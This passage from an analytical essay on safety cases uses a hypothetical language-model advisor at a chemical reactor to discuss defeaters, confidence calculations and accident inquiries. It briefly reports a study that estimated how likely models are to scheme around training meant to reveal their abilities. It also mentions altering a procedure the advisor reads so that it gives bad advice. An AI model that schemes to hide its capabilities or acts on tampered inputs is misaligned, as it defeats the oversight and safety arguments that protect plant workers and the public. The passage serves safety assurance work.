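or about one in 17 rather than one in 100. Buying a trip system that fails only once in 1,000 demands would reduce this to about one in 20. An expensive improvement would therefore achieve almost nothing while the bypass remained possible.

The owner changes the plant to refute the defeater, because a rule in the action checker that blocks the word "bypass" would still let through advice to raise the trip limit. A physical key now controls the bypass, the control room cannot alter the trip settings, and an instrument engineer who has not seen the advice holds the key. The engineers then test whether a determined operator can get round the lock. If nobody can, the sub-claim about the bypass stands, and so does the figure of one in 100.

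#### The missing start-up

During start-up, some of the usual advice is dangerous. Operators have to warm the mixture until the reaction begins. If the advisor responds to a rising temperature by recommending more cooling, the reaction may stall while ingredients keep flowing in. When the mixture warms up again, far more of it reacts at once than the cooling can handle.

The owner could analyse start-up and add it to the list as a fourth hazard. Narrowing the claim to exclude start-up is simpler, because the claim already assumes that the reactor is making its usual product. That assumption has to hold whenever the advisor is in use, so the software keeps the advisor off until the reactor reaches its normal temperature.

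The omission also raises a doubt about the rest of the list, since a team that forgot start-up may have forgotten cleaning or emergency shutdown too. Diemert and colleagues discuss a similar doubt about a list of component failures, which experienced people and a systematic method can answer only in part. The owner has a second team repeat the hazard study without seeing the first list, and accepts what remains as a residual doubt.

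#### The operators

Real projects have faced the last defeater. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* describes an eliminative argument about an AI that monitors data from a robotic arm in human spaceflight. One risk it covers is that ground operators will come to trust the AI and grow complacent. The argument guided the evaluation while the engineers were still developing the system.

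The reactor's owner has tested operators who were new to the advisor. To refute the defeater, the owner would need to test operators who have used the advisor for months, with its errors as rare as they are in service, which would take thousands of exercises. The owner can't accept the defeater as a residual doubt either, because if operators follow all the unsafe advice, the pessimistic accident rate is 0.0013 a year, above the limit of 0.001, even with a trip system that fails only once in 1,000 demands.

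The defeater therefore stands. The sub-claim that operators reject half of the unsafe advice is unsupported, which leaves the claims about the first two hazards and the top claim unsupported too. The claim about the bypass is still supported because it depends on a lock rather than on anyone's scepticism. The owner cannot use the case to justify switching the advisor on, although this does not prove that the advisor is dangerous.

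The owner can remove the defeater without new evidence about operators by assuming that they follow all the unsafe advice and reducing the risk elsewhere. For example, a trip system that fails once in 2,000 demands brings the rate down to 0.00065. The case then no longer needs the sub-claim about operators that the defeater challenged.

Barrett and colleagues considered a similar move in their case for the fictional robot maker. In one branch, inherited from DeepMind's case, they argued that the model was not capable enough to do harm. The defeater was that an AI might use strategies no human would, so comparing it with humans could understate the risk. They left this defeater open because they had no better threshold. An open defeater here would have been much more serious for a case that relied on inability alone, but theirs relied mainly on controls, and they saw a strong argument for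 removing the branch altogether.

### Checklists and records

The reactor's five defeaters came from thinking about one plant. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) looked for general types. They searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments that included defeaters, added their own arguments about small drones, and sorted the defeaters into seven categories.

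| Category | What it covers | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Fallacies in the argument | "The advisor has never caused a trip, so its advice is safe" |
| Contextual | Equipment faults, human error, wrong settings, failed monitoring, surroundings | Operators stop checking |
| Evidence validity | Tests or data that do not bear on the claim | Test cases taken from the manual |
| Requirements | Missing, wrong, ambiguous, outdated or conflicting requirements | No requirements for start-up |
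| Structural | Lack of backup, or parts that depend on each other | The shared flow meter |
| Adversarial | Deliberate interference | Someone alters a procedure that the advisor reads |
| Uncertainty | Gaps in knowledge, randomness, surprises | A side reaction that nobody has seen |

The table has already helped somewhat by showing that none of the five defeaters involved deliberate interference. For example, someone could alter a procedure and make the advisor give the same bad advice for weeks. However, the evidence behind the categories is thin, consisting of six safety arguments from ten papers. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and that people who work from a fixed list may stop looking for anything outside it.

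The same group later studied how engineers record defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and lists 16 things a record should contain, grouped under who, what, when, where, why and how. A card for the doubt about operators would record who raised it, that person's expertise, the sub-claim it attacks and the version of the advisor it concerns. It would also explain why the doubt matters, how serious it is and what should prompt another look, such as a run of exercises in which nobody rejects anything.

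The cards also preserve rejected arguments. If an assessor dismissed the start-up doubt in March because the advisor was off during start-up, an engineer who wants to have it on during start-up in October needs to know that reason. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems but have not yet tested them with users, so nobody knows whether they improve safety cases or just add paperwork.

### An application to frontier AI

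In their 2025 work on confidence, Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a template for arguing that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. The template listed eight defeaters. To estimate how likely each was to be true, they prompted 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play experts such as economists and policy analysts. The copies gave estimates, received a summary of all the answers and revised their estimates over up to five rounds.

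Seven of the eight defeaters received probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the possibility that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. The eighth, that models scheme to get around the training used to reveal their abilities, received 19%. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the case to remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

The estimates barely changed across ten runs of the procedure, but copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so this shows only that the method is repeatable. The panel was also better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 questions from a public forecasting site. Those questions had known outcomes, but nobody has established whether the eight defeaters are true.

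The study's advice on which defeaters to investigate first is more useful to a plant owner. It gives priority to doubts that are likely to be true, easy to investigate or likely to force large changes. At the reactor, the owner should settle the question of start-up before beginning a nine-month silent trial, because the answer determines which faults the trial must include.

Barrett and colleagues also found that residual doubts can be hard to assess. The template relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of AI-assisted attack, and one doubt is that the monitoring may be too slow. Accepting that doubt requires assessing the risk, but nobody can estimate the harm from an attack nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience. A plant has an advantage here because its trip system can respond to high temperature whatever the cause.

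### Defeaters written by language models

Searching for defeaters is slow, and several groups have tried giving the task to language models. *CoDefeater* (2024), by the group behind the taxonomy, tested the idea on two safety cases with some early success. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) tried something similar, using the categories of eliminative argumentation. The models in these studies are now old, so their limits are weak evidence about current models. Deciding which suggested defeaters are good remains a problem.

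The best figures on that problem come from a 2024 experiment by Viger and colleagues. A language model wrote 171 defeaters for two real safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN. Two safety experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it identified the flaw, located it and explained why it mattered.

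Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, calculated how well the two experts agreed. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Particle accelerator |
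|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where it lies | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The negative figure makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The experts gave the same mark to 42 of the 75 explanations of why the cruise-control defeaters mattered, or 56%. But both gave the top mark to most of the explanations, one to 55 and the other to 50, so they would have agreed on 57% by chance. They thought most of the explanations were specific and reasonable, but disagreed about which ones were not. A plant owner with a hundred machine-written doubts could use them as prompts for discussion, but shouldn't rely on a single expert to discard the weak ones.

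Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the marking, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. They trained it on defeaters that both experts had marked the same way, so the score is weak evidence of how well it marks defeaters the experts disagreed on, where an owner most needs help.

They also cite a 2025 objection by Graydon that much of this work treats hazards and equipment failures as defeaters. For example, "unless the pump seizes" describes a fault that a hazard study should already have found, while "unless the tests were on a different pump" describes a flaw in the argument. A generic search that produces mostly faults may not replace safety analysis, and an owner who already has a good hazard study may learn little from it.

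### When to stop looking

Someone can always think of another doubt. Diemert and colleagues concede that listing doubts only replaces the question of whether the claims are sufficient with "Have all doubts been identified?" They also consider it impractical to demand that no doubt remain.

The stopping rule in Assurance 2.0 comes from philosophy. Philosophers wanted to exclude beliefs that are true by luck. Suppose an operator believes that a pump is running because its light is green. The pump is running, but the light is stuck on green, and learning this would remove the operator's reason for the belief. A justification is indefeasible when no new information would change the conclusion. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby offers a more realistic version, that we cannot imagine any such information. He treats this as a test of whether a belief is justified, since knowing that it is true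 would require omniscience.

Under this rule, engineers working on a safety case can stop searching for defeaters once they have dealt with every known one and can think of no credible new information that would change the decision. Residual doubts can remain, because the engineers know about them and have decided to accept them. But the doubt about the reactor's operators means the search can't stop yet, because a single set of exercises with experienced crews could change the decision.

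The rule's weakness is that it depends on the imagination of the people who apply it. A tired team will run out of ideas sooner than a fresh one and satisfy the rule with a worse case. It helps to have two teams search separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first team finds 20 defeaters, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters. If it also found half of all defeaters, the total is about 30, and the teams have found 25 of them. The true total is probably higher, because a doubt that is hard for one team to think of is often hard for the other too.

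### Who should do the looking

The people who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they may choose doubts they can easily answer. Barrett and colleagues call this motivated reasoning in the 2025 study, and investigators found a serious example in the safety case for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor records make it easier to game an audit this way. Because a case with 40 refuted defeaters looks thorough even if all of them were trivial, they want each record to state how serious the doubt was.

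Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence in a claim or only restore it to its earlier level. If every refutation raised confidence, the owner of a safety case could strengthen it by inventing silly doubts and answering them. It seems more sensible to raise confidence only when the doubt could well have been true.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that the owner bring in challengers to find flaws. The team first attacks its own case, for example by supposing that it has failed and asking for the most likely reason. Experts from elsewhere in the company attack it next, followed by outsiders, and the team revises the case after each round. The challengers will be biased too, but in the opposite direction, like the prosecution in a trial. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system which found that the system could launch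 by accident. One of the people involved partly credited the reviewers' having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Outside challengers may hesitate to attack the most important claim if the reactor's owner chooses them, pays them and decides what they may see. They should be able to talk to operators without a manager in the room, and to attach a defeater that the owner cannot remove without a written answer. They also need to understand both the plant and how the model was tested, because a specialist in language models might never ask about reactor start-up, and a process engineer might not ask where the test cases came from.

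## How confident the case allows anyone to be

The reactor's owner has stopped relying on operators to reject bad advice and has chosen a trip system that should fail only once in 2,000 demands. If 1.3 unsafe recommendations a year get past the checker and operators follow all of them, the accident rate is 0.00065 a year, below the limit of 0.001. But any of the figures behind that result could be wrong, so whoever approves the advisor also needs to know how far to trust the result.

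Barrett and colleagues explain the difference between risk and confidence with a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow. If such forecasts are wrong one time in 20, people can be 95% confident in this one, and the 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is. Similarly, if a safety case claims with 90% confidence that a reactor will have 0.001 accidents a year, the accident rate is the risk and the 90% is the confidence in the argument for that rate.

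An owner can gain confidence in a claim by weakening it. The same evidence gives more confidence that the advice causes at most one accident in 1,000 years than that it never causes one. At the reactor, the limit of 0.001 restricts how far the owner can weaken the claim.

### A separate confidence argument

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose writing two linked arguments. The safety argument covers only the hazards and their controls. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. When writers mix the two, they tend to include anything that might be relevant to safety, and the case becomes so long that reviewers miss its weak points.

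The two arguments connect at three kinds of "assurance claim points", which mark each assertion in the safety argument that a reader could doubt.

| Kind of point | What the safety argument asserts | A doubt to answer at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them | Do a low error rate, a working checker and a reliable trip system really keep accidents below 0.001 a year? |
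| Context | A list or assumption is right for this system | Did a competent team write the hazard list, and for this reactor? |
| Evidence | The evidence is suitable and trustworthy | Did the engineers test the version of the advisor that is now in the control room? |

For each assertion in the safety case, the confidence argument has to include the grounds for it, what is unknown about it, and why the remaining gaps are too small to matter. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit. For example, if nobody has tested the advisor with two gauges that disagree, that test could go well or badly. A hostile reader can therefore also use a list of deficits to decide where to look for evidence against the case.

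The separation creates a risk that a busy manager will read only the safety argument, which now looks tidier than the evidence justifies. The method also doesn't put a number on confidence, which Hawkins and colleagues leave to people who think a number would be useful.

### Four views of one case

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes four ways to assess a case under Assurance 2.0, the method that treats a claim as unsupported while any defeater stands. Assessors look for support by checking whether the argument is logically sound and estimating how probable its claims are, which is the only one of the four that gives numbers. They also look for problems by challenging the argument with defeaters and examining the risk from doubts the owner has accepted.

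The argument must first be logically sound. Each step has to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true and not merely likely. This usually requires an extra condition, called a side-claim, such as that the hazard list is complete. The assessors must also judge that every premise is true and that no credible new information would change the decision.

Soundness is a yes-or-no judgement, so it can't distinguish a case with barely enough testing from one with plenty. Probabilities can express these degrees of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use them mainly to compare arguments, for example to see where more work would help most or how much less evidence is enough for a less dangerous system, and attach little significance to the absolute values.

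### The weight of evidence

An assessor may be confident in a claim for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence in the case. Confirmation measures separate the two by asking how much the evidence changes the assessor's belief. The British statistician I. J. Good developed one of them with Alan Turing while breaking codes in the Second World War. For a claim C and evidence E, it is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

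The ratio inside the brackets is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds that the claim is true. Irrelevant evidence scores zero.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an invented example in which software passes its tests, but the means of judging the results may be faulty. Correct software passes 98.53% of the time and incorrect software 33.07%. The example's figures imply that the software was already 98.5% likely to be correct before the test, and a pass raises that only to 99.49%. Correct software is only about 3 times as likely to pass as incorrect software, so Good's measure, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, is 0.47.

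At the reactor, an advisor that is unsafe 0.5% of the time is about 1,000 times as likely to pass all 149 fair test cases as one that is unsafe 5% of the time. A clean record therefore has a measure of about 3, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. An assessor who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should be 99.9% sure of the lower one after a clean record. An assessor who had given the lower rate only a 1% chance should be 91% sure of it.

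Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what the evidence measures from what the owner wants to infer from it. In the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in aircraft returning from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the engines needed the armour, because the count covered only aircraft that had survived, and those hit in the engines were less likely to return. The reactor's owner would be similarly misled by operators' reports of their consultations with the advisor if operators wrote up only the helpful ones.

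### Combining confidence in several claims

The reactor's accident rate depends on three sub-claims, now that operators no longer count as a protection. Suppose the assessors hold them with the following confidence, which is invented like the other figures for the reactor:

- The advisor makes unsafe recommendations at most 2% of the time (0.95).
- The checker misses at most 32.5% of them (0.90).
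- The trip system fails at most once in 2,000 demands (0.90).

If the three sub-claims are independent, the probability that all are true is the product of their probabilities, 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77. If the assessors don't know how the sub-claims are related, they can instead add the probabilities that each is false. The probability that at least one is false is at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.25, so the probability that all are true is at least 0.75.

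Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed these two rules for whole safety cases. In their December 2025 report, they no longer recommend either for general use, because both give very low values for large arguments and almost ignore how the argument works. A case with 100 items of evidence, each held with 0.99 confidence, gets 0.37 from the product rule and zero from the sum of doubts. In Barrett and colleagues' small example, each of seven components needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. Leaving evidence out can also raise the result. If the owner deleted the sub-claim about the checker, the product would rise from 0.77 to 0.86, although the argument would no longer support its conclusion.

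In the new method, a claim has several sub-claims because each rules out some of the ways the claim could be false. The assessors imagine all of these ways and treat confidence in the claim as the share, weighted by probability, that the sub-claims rule out. In the table, c is confidence in a sub-claim, d is the doubt 1 − c, and w is the share of the concerns that the sub-claim covers.

| Relation between the sub-claims | Formula | Result for 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 |
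|---|---|---|
| Diverse: independent grounds for the same claim | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 0.9995 |
| Contained: the grounds overlap completely | the largest of c₁, c₂ and c₃ | 0.95 |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate part of the claim | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | 0.92 with equal weights |
| Cumulative: each builds on the ones before | c₁ × P(c₂ given c₁) × P(c₃ given c₁ and c₂) | 0.77 if the later figures already assume that the earlier sub-claims are true |

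Diverse sub-claims are different ways of establishing the same thing. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers are 95% confident from tests that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5%. The engineers must then multiply this by their confidence in the side-claim that the methods are independent. If that is only 90%, the result is just under 90%, which is lower than the 95% they had from tests alone.

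A partitioned argument might divide the concerns by hazard. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else. Suppose also that confidence in the three sub-claims is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The assessors multiply the weighted average, 90.5%, by their confidence that the list is complete.

The average suits a question about the next fault, which will belong to only one of the groups. It seems less suitable for a claim that the reactor is safe from every hazard throughout its working life. If that claim needs three sub-claims, held with confidence 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, the chance that all of them are true can't exceed 0.90, but their equally weighted average is about 0.92.

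Cumulative sub-claims must all hold for the main claim to hold. Barrett and colleagues examined the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI system offline within a week of a new kind of attack. The developer had to detect the attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days, and then remove the system within another day. Confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. Adding up the doubts left zero confidence in the overall claim, while multiplying the three figures gave 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby now consider the product exactly right in this case, because each later figure already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded.

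The same three confidences give anything from 0.75 to 0.9995 depending on the formula, so a hostile reader should examine the choice of formula before the inputs. The reactor's owner should not call the sub-claims diverse just because the checker and the trip system are separate protections. The accident calculation already accounts for both by multiplying their failure rates, and it depends on all three figures being right. A reliable trip system is no reason to believe that the advisor's error rate is 2%. The right confidence for the reactor is therefore about 0.77, or 0.75 if the doubts may be related.

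### Belief networks, Dempster–Shafer methods and counts

When sub-claims affect one another in complicated ways, assessors can draw a Bayesian belief network. Each node is an uncertain statement, an arrow means that one statement affects the probability of another, and software recalculates the network when someone changes a value. At the reactor, a node for "the engineers misunderstood the reaction" could have arrows to both the marking of the test cases and the checker's rules. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend these networks for the parts of a case with complex dependencies. People have to build them by hand because the diagram of a safety argument doesn't record those dependencies.

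Dempster–Shafer methods let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. For example, an assessor might assign 0.6 to the checker being good enough and 0.1 to its not being good enough, leaving 0.3 uncommitted. Belief in the checker is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which is one minus the belief against it, is 0.9. The gap between the two measures the assessor's ignorance. However, researchers have proposed many rules for combining such judgements, and these rules give different results. Bloomfield and Rushby reject Dempster–Shafer methods for Assurance 2.0 because the methods assess logic, objections and strength in a single calculation.

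A third approach counts doubts. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, treats confidence as the "absence of doubt", which grows as engineers eliminate defeaters. The paper expresses confidence as a Baconian probability, which gives the number of defeaters eliminated and the total number. When the reactor's owner had dealt with four of the five defeaters, the count was 4|5, read as "four out of five". This isn't a probability in the usual sense, and it gives every doubt the same importance. The one remaining defeater left the top claim unsupported, and refuting 20 trivial doubts would have raised the count to 24|25 without changing that.

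### Graydon and Holloway's critique

These calculations may not deserve trust. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods. Five used belief networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related ideas, and one used weighted averages. The researchers reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results remained plausible. They found counterexamples to nine methods. Two of the others had no example they could reproduce, and the third had one that did not suit the test.

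One counterexample applies a belief-network method to a system with two hazards. With 85% confidence that the hazard list was complete, the method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list to 0.01%, the method still gave 86.4% confidence in safety, even though this meant the list was almost certainly incomplete.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that counterexample well in their 2025 report. They reply that anyone using Assurance 2.0 would reject the argument before any calculation, because nobody could judge a side-claim true with 0.01% confidence. In any case, their formula multiplies confidence in the two hazard sub-claims by confidence in the list. If confidence in the sub-claims is 90%, the result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.009% when it is 0.01%.

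Bloomfield and Rushby's reply to another objection is weaker. Suppose one sub-claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, for an average of 72.5%. If someone splits the first into ten smaller sub-claims, each still at 95%, the equally weighted average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. Giving each of the ten a tenth of the original weight would keep the average at 72.5%, but the assessors choose the weights and can choose ones that raise the result. The defence also relies on logical review to reject weak sub-claims, and Bloomfield and Rushby set no numerical boundary between the 0.01% that reviewers would reject and the 85% that they might accept.

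Graydon and Holloway complained more broadly that inventors supported their methods with little more than a plausible example. They wanted controlled experiments or studies of past systems. The best they found was an experiment by Cyra and Górski with 31 Master's students, who rated arguments on a five-point scale. When students rated the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and the method's results differed from the students' ratings by about as much. But the researchers used the same data to tune the method and to test it. The new formulas are better reasoned than the old ones, but the 2025 report has no experiment of this kind either, so they remain untested as predictions.

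### What practitioners do

Few people who write safety cases for a living use numerical methods to assess confidence in them. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). The interviewees had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance and came from industries including cars, aviation, defence, rail and nuclear power. All 19 used some form of review, 12 used defeaters and 9 used checklists. Only 2 had applied a numerical method to a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods, and one had a positive opinion.

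Some objected that nobody knows whether the methods work, and that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Others didn't see how to defend a figure like 86% to a regulator, or what to do if two experts chose different inputs. The methods also take considerable effort. One recent method needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above, so a real case with 500 parts would need at least 1,500 numbers.

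The participants came from the researchers' own professional contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the industry. Diemert helped develop eliminative argumentation, so these contacts may use defeaters more than most engineers do. The study still provides useful evidence that defeaters help. One participant's company had already produced safety cases for several releases of a product when it first looked for doubts systematically, and it found about 25 new problems, roughly a dozen of them hard to fix.

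Reviewing a safety case doesn't settle how confident anyone should be in it, and expressing confidence in words can mislead as badly as using numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, in which officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers trusted risk figures that took too little account of what engineers did not know. Assigning numbers may be most useful when it makes people explain which doubt worries them and why, even if nobody believes the overall figure.

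### What years without failure can support

Operating experience alone is unlikely to give the owner the confidence that the argument can't. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper, if a system has run for n hours without failing and nobody has any other information about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

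Aircraft makers get around this through careful design and analysis. If these have already given assessors good reason to believe that a system contains no critical faults, a much shorter record is enough. Aircraft makers also need initial assurance only for the first few aircraft and months, rather than for the whole life of the fleet. They can then use the growing record to justify the next period.

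Conservative Bayesian inference makes this precise. Let p be the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no critical faults and so will never fail dangerously. If it does have such faults, it fails on each use with some unknown probability q. After n uses without failure, the chance of another m without failure is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ].

The assessor doesn't know the failure rate q, so assumes the value that makes the result as low as possible. This is an intermediate value, because a high rate would probably have caused a failure already and a very low rate would be unlikely to cause one in the next m uses. The table gives the result for several priors.

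| Prior confidence that there are no critical faults | Lowest chance of an equally long run without failure | Lowest chance of a run ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 96% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 10% | 48% | 16% |
| 1% | 18% | 2% |

If assessors start out 95% sure that a system has no critical faults, a year without failure supports a confident claim about the next ten years. Most of that confidence comes from their prior belief, because a system without critical faults never fails. With a prior of 1%, the same record supports almost no claim about the next ten.

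*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this approach by finding the worst result across a collection of such problems. With better mathematics, assessors can avoid claiming more prior knowledge than they have, but they can't use it to determine whether the system has critical faults.

### Who can hold the prior

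Nobody can reasonably hold this prior for the reactor advisor. The owner's safety case allows for unsafe advice in 2% of consultations, which contradicts the belief that it never occurs. Even if the advisor had a perfect record, the owner would still need a reason to think that it has no dangerous faults. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) points out that a safety case can only set out reasons that already exist in a system's design, and warns that systems built with machine learning may lack the structure that could provide such reasons.

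A record of good performance across many tasks, even one that keeps improving, is a reason to expect a low error rate, but the prior requires 95% confidence that a model has no dangerous faults. That confidence is hard to reconcile with Kelly and colleagues' results. Their easy questions were unusually awkward for models, but even the five best models sometimes wrongly answered a repeat or close variant of a question.

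Engineers could check every answer if the task were limited to a short, fixed list of plant states, but then they would no longer need the model.

The prior probability of perfection is more plausible for a simple action checker. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues confine the idea to software simple enough to be "possibly perfect". A checker that passes only a few proven responses could qualify, because engineers can read all its rules and test it against every response it might receive.

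Even that checker would build up its record slowly, because the advisor sends it only about four unsafe recommendations a year. With a 95% prior, a year without a miss gives at least a 96% chance of ten more years without one, if the plant and the kinds of error stay the same.

The owner can claim a 2% error rate for the advisor without using the prior, because 149 fair test cases with no failures can support that claim directly. Claiming one unsafe recommendation in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such cases. Without a prior, the evidence for a language model can therefore support only modest claims, and the rest of the safety has to come from equipment that people understand better.

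### What the reactor's figure deserves

Based on the assessors' judgements, there is a 0.77 chance that all three sub-claims are true, which would make the accident rate at most 0.00065 a year. Confidence in the 0.001 limit may be slightly higher, because a small error in one figure would not push the rate above it. But the claim also depends on the list of hazards being complete. If the assessors are 90% confident that it is, the overall figure falls to 0.69, which is low for a claim about a runaway reaction.

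The size of the possible error matters as well. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report combines it with confidence in a short formula:

R = P × R(right) + (1 − P) × R(wrong),

where P is the chance that the argument is right, and the other two terms are the risk if it is right and if it is wrong. The same averaging works for each of the reactor's sub-claims. The table assumes that if a sub-claim is wrong, the advisor errs 5% of the time, the checker catches nothing, or the trip system fails once in 100 demands.

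| Quantity | Confidence | If right | If wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations per year | 0.95 | 4 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Share that the checker misses | 0.90 | 32.5% | 100% | 39% |
| Trip failures per demand | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.00145 |

If the three doubts are independent, multiplying the averages gives about 0.0024 accidents a year, more than twice the limit. The earlier figure of 0.00065 looked safe only because it left out the chance of being wrong. Neither figure includes the risk from a missing hazard.

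Most of the increase comes from the trip system. The owner has the same 0.90 confidence in the checker, but a useless checker would only triple the accident rate, while a trip system that fails once in 100 demands would multiply it by 20. If better evidence raised confidence in the trip system to 0.99, the average accident rate would fall to about 0.001, which is the limit. Removing all doubt about the advisor's error rate would lower the average accident rate by only 7%.

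Direct evidence that the trip system fails no more than once in 2,000 demands would require about 6,000 demands without a failure, more than any single reactor will produce. But the makers of valves and sensors can pool records from many near-identical devices, which nobody can do for an advisor set up for one plant. The owner should therefore spend the next part of the budget on the trip system before running more tests of the language model.

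## What accident inquiries found wrong with safety cases

The 0.69 confidence in the reactor's safety case depends on the assumption that its writers looked hard for danger and that whoever approved it had read it. Inquiries into British accidents have found safety cases where neither was true. The worst was for a military aircraft, and the lawyer who investigated the aircraft's loss wanted to abolish the name "safety case".

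### Piper Alpha and Ladbroke Grove

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a system of written permits meant to prevent this mistake. An operator at the reactor would make a similar mistake by relying on the advisor and starting the standby pump while its inlet valve is shut.

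Cullen recommended that offshore operators write safety cases. Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, explains that rules alone could never have kept up with changes in technology and would have held back new ideas, including safer ones. Offshore installations also differ too much for one set of rules to suit them all. Cullen still wanted some detailed rules, so operators had to follow those as well as write safety cases.

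In October 1999, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit another, killing 31 people. Cullen led the inquiry into this crash too. Railway companies had safety cases by then, and witnesses were scathing about them. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, collects the criticisms. Companies wrote the cases mainly to satisfy the regulations and filled them with unnecessary detail. Many hired consultants to write them, which a railway inspector called "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

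An auditor who only checked the reactor's paperwork would confirm that a report on 149 test cases exists. It would be better to pick ten of the cases and ask where each fault came from, which would have revealed that the engineers took their first set from the manual the advisor searches.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that had been in service since 1969. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod known as XV230 was flying over Afghanistan and had just refuelled in mid-air. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes what followed. A fire warning and a smoke warning went off almost together. The crew turned towards Kandahar airfield, but they could not reach the part of the fuselage that was on fire, and it had no fire suppression system. Six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of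 another aircraft saw XV230 explode. All 14 people on board died.

The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to find out how this could have happened, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Fuel had collected in a bay beside a fuel tank and touched a pipe carrying air at about 400 degrees. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review's summary, concludes that the fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, with a leaking coupling as the second possibility. The danger had built up in three steps. The manufacturer fitted one hot pipe in about 1969, and its successor added another in about 1979 and modified the aircraft for mid-air refuelling in about 1989.

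The safety case should have brought those three decisions together. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the review that Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, by then called BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

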